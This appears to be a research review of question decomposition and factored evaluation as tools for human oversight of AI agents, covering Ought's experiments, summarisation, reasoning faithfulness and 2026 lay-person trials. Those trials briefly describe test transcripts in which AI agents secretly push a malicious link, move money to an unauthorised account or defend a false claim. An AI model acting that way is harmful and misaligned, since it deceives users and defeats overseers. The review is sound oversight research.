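A ratio of 10 is far better than any approver's, but it depends on a single false claim, and one more would have halved it. With the other settings, the ratio is about the same as for volunteers looking at a conventional permission prompt.

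The successful settings all depended on the most sceptical judge of each step. The 1st percentile of seven or eight judgments is very nearly the lowest, so a claim passed only if that judge gave it a modest chance. This worked better than taking a middling opinion because Ought's judges tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most claims, including most of the false ones. They also disagreed a great deal about the same step. Some true claims looked obviously true to every judge, but no false claim looked obviously false to all of them.

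So if one person in a group strongly objects to a step, the objection may be worth more than the others' approval. The clinic can't make much use of that with only one manager, who might answer as the sceptic did or as the others did. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises the worry that one person's judgment may not settle a subtask. That worry was about difficult research questions, but here it applied even to quotations from film reviews.

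But with the best of the strict settings, the method rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. That might be acceptable for deleting the old keys, where a mistaken "no" only keeps them in the safe for a while. It would be a poor way to decide whether to install the new ones, because every mistaken "no" leaves the exposed keys in use.

### Where the judgments went wrong

Ought studied the errors using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, so the counts below don't come from the result with 0.69 accuracy. It found 9 false positives (false claims that passed) and 12 false negatives (true claims that failed). The published rates for this setting imply 8 false positives, but the difference matters little. A tree can appear under more than one cause. Ought had not tested any of the remedies.

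| Cause | Trees | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **False positives (9 trees)** | | |
| Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 | Let rebuttals explain as well as quote; train judges |
| A single step was too complex | 8 | Simpler steps and larger trees; more practice |
| Evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Let rebuttals explain; train people on figurative language |
| The root claim was not necessarily false | 3 | Have several people review root claims |
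| The rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 | Review the rebuttals |
| **False negatives (12 trees)** | | |
| Evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 | Deeper trees |
| It was unclear whether the root claim was true | 5 | Have several people review root claims |
| The tree gave no clear evidence | 3 | Review the trees |
| The claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 | Review the trees |
| Intermediate claims were too specific | 3 | Review the trees |

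One false positive concerned a review of a film that China had banned. The root claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world anyway. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. No subclaim connected the excitement to the politics, though together the subclaims seem to imply the root claim. Judges missed this gap, and the expert who wrote the rebuttal could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, which cannot show that something is absent.

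Several of Ought's trees failed because of the kind of gap between the parts and the conclusion that the agent's final check at the clinic is meant to catch. If the agent never asked whether an insurer requires the clinic to keep its old records readable, no one could tell from eight correct answers that the question was missing. A manager who has heard the root question might think of the insurer, but a judge who sees only one step is very unlikely to.

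The false negatives had more to do with the experts than with the judges. In 8 of the 12 trees, mistakes by the people who wrote the claims, subclaims or quotations contributed substantially. In others, the evidence was spread across whole paragraphs, and short quotations lost the context that made their meaning clear.

### Did splitting fail, or did the experiments?

One can read these results as a failure of the method. The tasks were modest, yet splitting them took roughly twelve times as much work on the SAT questions and left 36 of the 40 programming puzzles unsolved. Many of the participants came from organisations that wanted the idea to succeed. The method had several further advantages with the film reviews. Experts wrote claims that would suit trees of depth 2, the claims stayed close to the text, and the same expert wrote each claim and the argument for it. Some judges saw more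 than one step of a tree, although Ought asked about this and excluded judgments from those who said it had influenced them. Even so, the verdicts were only moderately accurate at the best settings and close to chance at others.

Ought read the results differently because its trees were tiny, its instructions to judges changed along the way, and it suspected from the wide disagreement that people had not understood the task. It expected a tree of depth 5 to settle many more claims than one of depth 2, because each step could be simpler. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) likewise lists larger trees, better guidelines and more varied evidence as changes that should improve the results.

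The disagreement is about whether steps get easier faster than they multiply. Extra levels should help reduce the false positives that came from overly complex steps. But they also create more places where somebody must judge whether the parts add up to the whole, and under a weakest-link rule every added step is another chance to reject a true claim. An experiment with deeper trees could have measured both effects. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in debates about AI alignment, replied to Evans that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had planned.

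Ought gave a partial answer in 2022, saying that when an experiment failed, it had been hard to tell whether the method didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it better. Choosing the task had felt about as difficult as designing the method, and the findings seemed brittle and unlikely to carry over to real use. By then Ought was building Elicit, where researchers' actual questions determined what to break down.

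That uncertainty is a reasonable defence of factored cognition as a research programme, which is meant for enormous trees and models that have had time to learn how to use them. It is a weaker defence of using it at the clinic, where the manager will have a small tree, no practice and one evening, much like the participants in these experiments. The manager's best hope of doing better is to use what the participants lacked, such as an agent that has kept track of the whole problem, and drives the manager can test.

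None of the experiments tested people who lacked the expertise to understand the material. The judges lacked a text and the relay players lacked time, but an ordinary reader could have understood the record and film reviews. The manager could read everything written about the clinic's keys and still not know what to make of it. Stuhlmüller acknowledged in 2019 that withholding an article was only a model of the real difficulty, and hoped to move on to physicists answering questions from a judge who knew no physics.

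## What do experiments with models answering the pieces show?

When Ought's groups failed, nobody could be sure whether the cause was the way the questions were split or the people answering them. Using language models instead of people removes part of that uncertainty. Researchers can give a model the same questions whole and in pieces, hundreds of times, and count the right answers. If splitting fails even though the model can answer every piece, the problem must be in how the pieces were chosen, how the answers were combined, or what the pieces left out.

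These experiments test whether the structure works when the answerer is competent, not whether a practice manager would answer the pieces well. Their results are close to a best case for the technical questions in the clinic's tree. They show much less about the questions on storerooms and opening hours, where the manager knows things that no model does.

In some early tests, the research group EleutherAI asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. When GPT-3 had to give the result immediately, it was right 15% of the time on the simplest expressions and 2% on those with three levels of nesting. When it wrote out one step at a time, those scores rose to 66% and 17%. But on multiple-choice word problems it scored 21–22% with or without worked examples, compared with 20% for guessing. An arithmetic expression shows how to divide it into steps,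 while a word problem requires someone to work out which calculations to do first.

### Summaries of books the judges had not read

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split the task of summarising an entire novel into pieces. The labellers OpenAI paid to write and judge summaries needed more than 13 hours to read and summarise a whole book, over 50 times as long as they needed for one piece.

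The tree of subtasks was fixed. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries and repeated this until a single summary covered the book, usually three levels above the passages. With each piece, the model also received earlier summaries from the same level as context.

To train the model, labellers wrote example summaries or chose the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so a labeller could approve a faithful summary of a mistaken one. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the book, but their models could take in only a limited amount of text. Labellers also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. The clinic's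 manager could miss a mistake in the same way if the agent showed them only its own summary of a test.

For the final evaluation, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, but its average rating was well below that of summaries written by people. Ratings for whole books were also lower than for any of the separate pieces, because mistakes accumulated as summaries were combined. Wu and colleagues did not train a model on whole books for comparison, so their results show that splitting made the task practical to supervise but don't show whether it produced better summaries.

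The summaries often read like lists of events. They confused characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Anyone checking the summary against only that passage could easily have accepted the mistake.

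### Does the final answer depend on the pieces?

A person can inspect a list of subquestions and answers, but this is useful only if the model's conclusion comes from them. A model might reach its conclusion some other way and write plausible steps to go with it. Researchers call reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model related to Anthropic's Claude 1.3. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

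- In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in ordinary prose and then answers.
- In decomposition in one context, it writes subquestions ("When was the band The Shins formed?") and answers them one after another, with the original question in view.
- In decomposition in separate contexts, each subquestion goes to a fresh call of the model that sees nothing of the original question. A final call receives the original question with all the subanswers and chooses an answer.

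The researchers could not observe the model's actual reasoning, so they measured faithfulness indirectly. They cut the written reasoning short at different points and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. If it did, it had probably not relied on the missing part. They also inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. In a third test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model's reasoning never mentioned this hint, so any fall in accuracy indicated that the hint had influenced the answer in a way a reader of the reasoning could not see.

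| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition, one context | Decomposition, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Reliance on the full reasoning (score, higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy after a wrong hint (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

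With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model was right 79.7% of the time. Against that baseline, answering the subquestions in separate contexts kept only a third of the accuracy gained from chain of thought, but it made the answer depend much more on what the model had written. A different hidden influence, making "A" the right answer in every worked example, had little effect on any of the three methods.

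Separate contexts probably reduce the effect of hints because the call that looks up when a band formed doesn't include the hint. The final call does include it, which may explain the remaining drop of 9.2 points. The clinic's agent could get the same protection by asking a second model what else depends on the old keys, without mentioning the proposed deletion.

The stronger dependence is also a risk, because a wrong subanswer can change the decision. Even with separate contexts, about two-thirds of the final answers stayed the same despite an inserted mistake, perhaps because other steps were enough to settle the question.

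The model also wrote some subquestions that were not self-contained. When it got no useful answer, it sometimes repeated the question instead of adding the missing information. In other cases the subanswers supported more than one option, and the model picked one without explaining why. A manager would have trouble following such a list, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not test human readers.

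### When splitting still helps newer models

On an easy question, a model is nearly always right without help, so splitting mostly adds opportunities for error. On a hard one, the pieces may be enough easier to make up for this. If nothing repairs a mistake once it happens, splitting improves accuracy when:

P(good split) × P(all pieces right) × P(answers combined correctly) > P(whole question right)

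Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, looked for the "transition point", the difficulty at which splitting a problem starts to work better than solving it whole. They used Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave the methods comparable amounts of computation. One task was to take a particular letter from each word in a list and join the letters. When the model was given worked examples of the same task, splitting began to do better somewhere between 20 and 50 words. On a task that involved replacing words with their lengths and reversing the order, it began to do better between five and seven words. Wrong answers to pieces often carried through to the final result, even though the model was allowed to fix them when combining the answers.

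Splitting a question also uses more text. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared methods using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The best overall method planned the subtasks and carried them out in separate calls. It averaged 69.4 points across the tests, compared with 65.7 for chain of thought, but used about four times as much text. It scored lower on school mathematics (90.8 against 93.5) and much higher on a writing task built around ten trivia questions (63.9 against 51.3). The researchers then built a system that chooses a method for each question. It used a single call in about 85% of cases, though partly because it tries methods that use less text first when an answer looks doubtful.

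Stronger models still benefit when there is a lot to read. In the *Recursive Language Models* experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered questions about long inputs by reading the whole input, by writing code to search it, or by searching it with code and also passing parts to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| Task | Whole input | Search with code | Search and pass on parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a collection of code | 24 | 58 | 62 |
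| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91 |
| Labelling and counting many entries | 44 | 36 | 56 |
| Finding matching pairs of entries | 0.1 | 44 | 58 |

Some scores in the first column are low because the inputs were too long for GPT-5 to accept. But the inputs in the last row fitted easily, and GPT-5 still failed almost completely when it had to handle everything at once. Much of the improvement came from searching with code. Passing on parts added between 3 and 20 points for GPT-5, but it lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on two of the four tasks.

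*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that combined separate questions in one prompt instead of splitting a question up. The researchers chose difficult science questions that Claude Opus 5 had answered correctly in all three attempts. When ten of them shared a prompt, the model's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. With six questions that had not been selected this way, it fell by only 0.9 points.

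The likely reason is that models think less about each question when they answer several at once. For a typical combination of model and test, reasoning per question shrank roughly in proportion to k^−0.54, where k is the number of questions. With ten questions, each gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Asking questions together does the most harm on those that need long reasoning, and little or none on simple factual ones. The clinic's agent should therefore use a separate call for a question such as how much its rehearsal proves, but it can safely look up several dates and file locations in one call.

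### A million small steps, and a few hard ones

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took splitting to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 1% of them wrong would usually fail within the first few hundred moves.

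The researchers used a separate model call for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, the system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

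But the researchers had supplied the strategy, and every step had the same form. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and they tested only the first. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way, or can be divided only in ways that nobody can feasibly find.

Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any particular wrong one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tests a similar method on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. With one move per call and voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time for n = 14 and 96% of the time for n = 16. It never solved n = 15, which takes fewer moves than n = 16, so length can't explain the failure. At n = 15, the model got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the mistake.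 Later calls couldn't correct it because each received only the current position and treated it as correct.

Giving the model more context solved the problem. When the votes on a move differed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model work out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then vote again. GPT-5.2 then solved n = 15 every time. This method would still miss a mistake shared by all the first votes, because the model votes again only when they differ.

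Different models had trouble with largely different moves. If the agent's model misjudges what its rehearsal proves, it may make the same mistake each time it is asked again. One answer from a different model or the IT supplier could be more useful than five more from the same model.

### A capable splitter and a weaker answerer

Most experiments use the same model to split questions and answer them, but a few separate the roles. Liu and colleagues paired three sizes of a model on mathematics problems and found that a stronger answerer improved results much more than a stronger splitter. That would be unfavorable for the clinic, where the manager who answers the agent's questions knows less than the agent about technical matters such as encryption.

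GPT-5-mini did well with parts chosen by GPT-5, though, and GPT-4.1-mini completed a million moves once it had the strategy. In those experiments, the weaker model could handle the pieces it was given. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) illustrates what happens when the pieces are too hard. Three small models had to write programs in a specialised language they hadn't been trained to use. Even with splitting, they solved only 12 to 20 of 200 tasks. Splitting raised one model's successes from 5 to 15, but that model still failed more than 90% of the tasks.

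A good split for one answerer may therefore be useless for another. The manager could follow "Open a file from each drive and see whether a patient's record appears," but wouldn't know how to begin with "Check whether the backups use the current key," even though it is about as short and would establish much the same fact.

### If the model could answer the whole question anyway

Strong models often answer a short question well without splitting it. One could argue that the agent should therefore answer the root question itself, and split it only so that a person can follow and check the parts.

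The premise is fairly convincing for the clinic. The plan fits on a page and has only a few steps, so the agent doesn't face a million moves. It may have to search long logs, but it can do that without the manager. Better models should also move the transition point towards harder questions, so splitting would improve accuracy in fewer cases.

But even a very capable agent still needs the manager for unrecorded facts and for decisions about risk, so checking is not the only reason left to split a question. The experiments in this section could hardly measure how much splitting helps with those needs, because the models either received the necessary information or could use their general knowledge.

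The argument also assumes that a person can check the parts. Wu and colleagues say that their tree lets a reader trace a doubtful fact back to the original passage, but they did not measure how often readers succeed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues showed that separate contexts make the conclusion depend more on the written answers. Without that dependence, the manager could correct a subanswer without changing the agent's conclusion. Trials with people are needed to test whether the manager would notice the wrong subanswer.

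In the 2023 experiment, this dependence lowered accuracy by about four percentage points compared with chain of thought. That loss may be acceptable when the action is permanent, and the agent can still use its own answer. It can answer the root question as a whole, withhold the result from the manager, and compare it with the answer built from the pieces. Suppose the agent concludes from its network search that the old keys are safe to delete, but the first drive won't open without them. The disagreement is a good reason to keep the keys and find out what the search missed.

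## What happened when lay people answered subquestions written by a current model?

Two trials in 2026 closely resembled the clinic's situation, because people with no special training answered some of the subquestions that a language model had written. Xu and colleagues published the first in May. Their trial was smaller than the second, but they read the subquestions afterwards and could often tell why splitting a question had failed.

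### Nine subquestions, two of them for people

The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine existing tests. The questions covered facts, long stories, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. In three of the tests, the task was to read transcripts of an AI assistant at work and judge whether its behaviour was suspicious.

Xu and colleagues first had 420 people answer without help. They recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, at £15 an hour. The participants could search the web and consult AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. Their majority answer was right on 49.9% of 952 test questions, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini.

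With a gap that large, asking a person makes sense only where the model is unsure. The researchers therefore tried splitting on 191 questions, those in each test where the model was least confident. They used 69 of these to set thresholds and reported results for the other 122. A new group of 59 people received the subquestions. Another 46 saw the whole question with the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each.

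GPT-5-mini wrote roughly nine subquestions per question, and the 20% that fell below the 0.8 confidence cut-off went to people. The model also wrote the final answer, so the last column below measures the whole procedure, not only how well people answered. The counts are calculated from the published percentages for majority answers.

| Questions | Total | People alone | Model alone | People shown two answers | People given subquestions |
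|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that need several searches | 20 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Logic and language puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Transcripts: Hidden Agenda | 7 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Transcripts: SHADE-Arena | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Transcripts: Web of Lies | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
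| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 47 | 36 |

People working alone got 35% of these questions right, compared with 30% when the questions were split into subquestions. When the researchers counted each participant separately, accuracy fell from 28.4% to 26.3%. These drops are small enough to be chance, but neither result is an improvement. Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that both kinds of help raised human accuracy on these questions, but only the two suggested answers did.

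The total depends heavily on the mix of questions. Without the 17 transcripts, splitting would be slightly ahead, with 36 of 105 answers right against 34. The separate rows are more useful to the clinic than the average, though most contain fewer than 20 questions.

### Where splitting seemed to help

The most believable gain is on questions of fact that need several searches, such as finding the politician who joined a BBC council in the year of two other events. Each search can be a separate subquestion, and someone with a search engine can answer it without knowing what it is for. People answered nearly half of the subquestions in this test, a larger share than in any other, so they clearly contributed. The majority answer was correct on only two more questions, but individual accuracy rose from 32% to 49%.

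The gain on long stories looks bigger, but it is weaker evidence that lay people's answers helped. GPT-5-mini answered 99.5% of those subquestions itself and asked people about roughly one subquestion across 30 stories. The final score of 10 out of 16 was the same as the model's score without any people. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subquestions helped by directing attention to the relevant passages. That may be true, but almost all of that attention was the model's. A practice manager who approves seven answers that the agent has already written would contribute about as little.

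Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult specialist questions. With subquestions, people solved two that neither people nor the model had solved alone, one about a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about the permeability of textiles. The researchers think the subquestions gave people a starting point for their searches. However, people who saw two suggested answers also got two right, so the subquestions may not explain the result.

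On the puzzles, splitting the questions made almost no difference, and some of the splits left out the hard part. For some logic puzzles, the model translated each character's statement into symbols with full confidence but wrote no subquestion about which combination of statements could be true. It then had to work that out alone while writing the final answer.

### Science questions that stayed hard

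On graduate-level science, the number of right answers fell from 6 to 1 out of 12. The one success was an organic chemistry problem whose reagents came in a fixed order, so the steps made natural subquestions. The others required weighing several expert considerations together, such as a molecule's symmetry and the readings from an instrument that reveals its structure. A lay person can't answer the pieces of such a question much better than the whole.

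Lack of expertise only partly explains the errors. On some questions, the model answered every subquestion itself with a confidence of at least 0.90, passed none to people, and was still wrong. The model had answered 4 of the 12 questions correctly without splitting them, so splitting seems to have hurt the model's performance too. The final step accepted the confident subanswers and had no way to catch mistakes in them.

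The starting figure of 6 out of 12 may be too high, because lay people shouldn't be able to answer half of a set of questions that experts wrote to resist web searches. Across the whole science test, participants chose the first option 38% of the time, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice tests. Xu and colleagues treat this as a modest bias, but the first option was always the right answer in this study, so the figure can't separate bias from knowledge. Some participants may also have asked an AI tool. Even if the starting figure is too high, the score of 1 out of 12 with splitting is below the 3 that guessing among four options would average.

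### Ten subquestions about gardening

In one of the transcripts, an AI tutor gives someone gardening advice while secretly trying to get them to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten subquestions about gardening, including how to remove weeds, which groundcover to plant and how to keep cats away. None were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person could answer all ten correctly and learn nothing about the root question.

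The model did much the same with an agent that secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. It wrote 14 subquestions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them with high confidence, and gave none to people. In a third case, an assistant was defending a false claim. The model checked the claim, but the two subquestions it gave to people were about sources and other possible motives, not directly about whether the assistant was being deceptive.

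Splitting the question into subquestions gave the wrong answer for all 17 transcripts. Coin tosses would get all 17 wrong about once in 131,000 attempts. Two-thirds of the transcripts in the full tests were deceptive, so answering "not suspicious" every time should have got a few right. Xu and colleagues don't explain the zero score. One possibility is that the final answers were about gardening and payments and often weren't a yes or a no.

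These transcripts were not especially hard to judge as a whole. People alone got 9 of the 17 right, people with two suggested answers got 13, and the model alone got 14. The confidence threshold did not guard against errors, because across the three tests of deception, the model's confidence was about as likely to be higher on a wrong answer as on a right one. It therefore could not be used to identify where a person was needed.

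To keep the root question from disappearing in this way, Xu and colleagues propose telling the model what kind of judgment the question calls for and requiring it to include the step that determines the answer.

### A larger trial that kept the purpose in view

Shi and colleagues tried a version of that remedy in July and August 2026. Their method starts from a stated objective and tells people why each subquestion matters. The trial had 3,957 questions and 416 participants, with three people per question in each condition. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the subquestions.

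The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 3,163 questions the researchers kept for testing, with the three people's answers combined by a majority-style vote.

| Questions | Total | People alone | Gemini alone | People given subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that need web searches | 240 | 80.4 | 89.2 | 76.7 |
| Cultural knowledge | 1,227 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 72.8 |
| Puzzles and reasoning | 238 | 39.9 | 47.1 | 48.3 |
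| Fair treatment of groups | 58 | 37.9 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| Which reply another person preferred | 412 | 46.1 | 48.8 | 44.7 |
| Whether a household robot's task is safe | 511 | 84.7 | 83.6 | 84.1 |
| Transcripts: Liar's Bench | 371 | 46.9 | 42.6 | 48.0 |
| Transcripts: SHADE-Arena | 106 | about 61 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| All | 3,163 | 64.6 | 64.9 | 66.5 |

Accuracy on deception tests did not collapse again. On SHADE-Arena, one of the tests where splitting had previously scored zero, people with subquestions were right 72% of the time. On Liar's Bench, which asks whether an assistant's last message is deceptive, they were right only 48% of the time, about chance. The model and the number of rounds had changed along with the stated purpose, so the remedy may not account for all of the improvement.

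The gain on lookups did not recur either, and people did slightly worse with subquestions than without them. The model that wrote the subquestions could not search the web in this trial, which may have led it to suggest wrong answers. Gemini's own 89.2% comes from a version with search. The 20 factual questions in the earlier trial were also ones where the model was unusually unsure. The two results therefore don't strictly conflict, but the larger trial weakens the case that splitting questions helps people look things up.

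Two of the scores with subquestions match Gemini's exactly, possibly because people often had little to do except read the model's answers. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subanswers, and it left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions.

Shi and colleagues also measured people's accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong, where a person's judgment matters most. People working alone got 36.2% of those right, and people given subquestions got 21.8%. On questions Gemini got right, subquestions raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. People given subquestions therefore did better overall because they agreed with the model more often, even though they corrected fewer of its mistakes.

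The robot test is closest to what the clinic's manager has to do, since participants decided whether an AI system should carry out a task. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people alone gave the right answer 89.7% of the time and people with subquestions 84.9%, so the share of unsafe plans they missed rose from about 10% to 15%. Subquestions did make people better at accepting safe plans, but rejecting unsafe ones matters more when an agent is about to delete something permanently.

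One example shows how plausible subanswers can mislead people. Participants had to guess which of two replies a user had preferred in a conversation about the bad effects of music. The replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether those points resembled what the user had seen in a film. Three people working alone correctly chose that reply. Three others saw subanswers in which Gemini claimed that the user hadn't mentioned a film, that the question about it was therefore irrelevant or made up, and that the other reply was better overall. All three chose the other reply. Nobody in the trial saw the earlier part of the conversation, where the film may well have come up.

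As far as the records show, participants were not randomly assigned to the conditions, so some of these differences may reflect who took part. On the cultural questions, the software also initially discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but it discarded hardly any of the answers from people with subquestions. Until the researchers corrected this error, it accounted for most of the apparent benefit of splitting the questions on that test.

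### Why showing the model's answers can backfire

Overreliance means following an assistant's wrong answer when the person would have done better without it. People often follow a wrong answer when the assistant shows it to them. In the trial by Xu and colleagues, people who saw the model's two likeliest answers adopted one of them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on the others, though the smaller gain could be chance. They also tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

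Xu and colleagues describe the screen in two incompatible ways, so it is unclear whether the subquestions caused overreliance in that trial. They first write, when describing their method, that participants saw the model's proposed answer to every subquestion, with a green or orange badge showing its confidence. But when they discuss the results, they say participants didn't see the model's answers, and give this as a reason why splitting the question caused less overreliance.

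The evidence for less overreliance is also weaker than it looks. Copying the model would raise a person's accuracy on the 46 questions the model got right, and splitting did not raise accuracy on those questions. But 14 of the 46 involved transcripts, where accuracy with splitting was zero for unrelated reasons, so splitting could easily have raised accuracy on the other 32.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested more carefully which parts of a model's work people should see. The task was to decide whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini was accurate. A checking model split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority answer of people working alone. On the 280 sentences where the checking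 model was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the model on 60.5%.

The researchers then gave nine groups different parts of the model's work and compared them with a tenth group that had no help. Accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences clearly improved only in the group that saw the search results and selected quotations without the model's explanation or verdict. When the model's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did not mislead them.

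People who also saw the explanation and verdict did better still when the model was right, at around 85%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, although they saw an on-screen warning that the verdict could be incorrect. Showing two opposing arguments avoided this problem but didn't help when the model was right, perhaps because there was too much to read.

Jain and colleagues got their best result by using the model's answer for sentences where its confidence was high and having people judge the others with the evidence. This raised accuracy to 91.3%, from 87.7% for the model alone. They chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, which may slightly inflate the result, and many participants had practised in earlier rounds. In a later round, people had improved so much with practice that the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the model's full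 output with its confidence made them do worse.

For question B2 at the clinic, the equivalent is to ask the manager to open a file from the backup drive and report what appears. If the agent first writes "The drive opens without the old keys (95% confident)", the manager has a reason not to walk to the storeroom and check. A practice manager will answer such questions perhaps once a year, so the finding that evidence stops helping experienced people matters less here.

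### Asking for preferences instead of facts

Some of the manager's questions have no answer that a model could look up, because they ask what the clinic wants. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, studied a task made almost entirely of such questions. Someone who knows little about software wants a website, and the system has to turn a vague request into a detailed requirements document. It works as follows:

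1. Build a tree of topics from the request. The five main branches are the product overview, core functions, requirements such as speed and security, business rules, and design.
2. Go to the next unsettled topic, finishing one branch before starting another.
3. Ask the user to choose or rank options. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
4. Summarise the user's preferences on that topic, add them to a running record, and revise the rest of the tree to fit.
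5. When every topic is settled, write the document from the tree and the record.

The researchers tested this on 37 cases based on real websites. For each case, a language model had written a description of what the owner supposedly wanted. The score is the share of that description's requirements that the finished document met. For comparison, a coding tool wrote a document without asking any questions, and each model also wrote one after an ordinary conversation with the user. The percentages in the last two columns are relative gains.

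| Model writing the document | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of choices | Gain over conversation | Gain over no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 33% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 9% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 | 54% | 19% |

The 54% gain in Zhou and colleagues' summary is the best of the three cases, and the comparison is weak because, with Gemini, an ordinary conversation produced a worse document than asking nothing. Weighting the five parts of the document equally would also reduce that gain to about 31%. With Claude, the tree was only slightly better than the coding tool. Still, it did better with all three models, and websites that another model built from its documents also met more of the requirements.

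Two features seem to have contributed. In a separate test on the first two branches, replacing open questions with choices gave a modest improvement, and carrying preferences forward through the tree gave a larger one. The clinic's agent could use both. For example, if the manager says the clinic can't open late tomorrow, the agent should stop offering plans that might overrun.

The main weakness is that nearly all the users were simulated. The language model DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert and was given the full description of the intended website. Its choices matched those of people given the same description 67.7% of the time, while two people's choices matched 72.2% of the time. That makes it a fair substitute for a person who already knows what they want, but real people often don't. A practice manager, for example, may never have considered how to weigh stolen records against lost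 ones. GPT-5 and Claude couldn't play the part because they would not answer "don't know" or "don't care".

Zhou and colleagues also hired one human non-expert to work through ten cases, and the documents matched the intended websites better as the person answered more questions. This suggests that a human can use the method, but the person received the requirements beforehand, and nobody tried the same cases in an ordinary conversation for comparison.

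A published excerpt from those sessions, about a website that monitors how quickly other websites load, shows how the choices can go wrong. The system asked how sensitive the site's alerts should be, how to define "slow" and which regions to cover, and told the user to reply "use recommended" if unsure. The user did so for the first two questions, so those answers reflect the system's preferences and none of the user's. That is reasonable for a website, where a sensible default is usually fine and the owner can change it later. But if the clinic's agent marks "delete the old keys now" as recommended and the manager accepts, the agent has learned very little about how much risk the clinic is willing to take.

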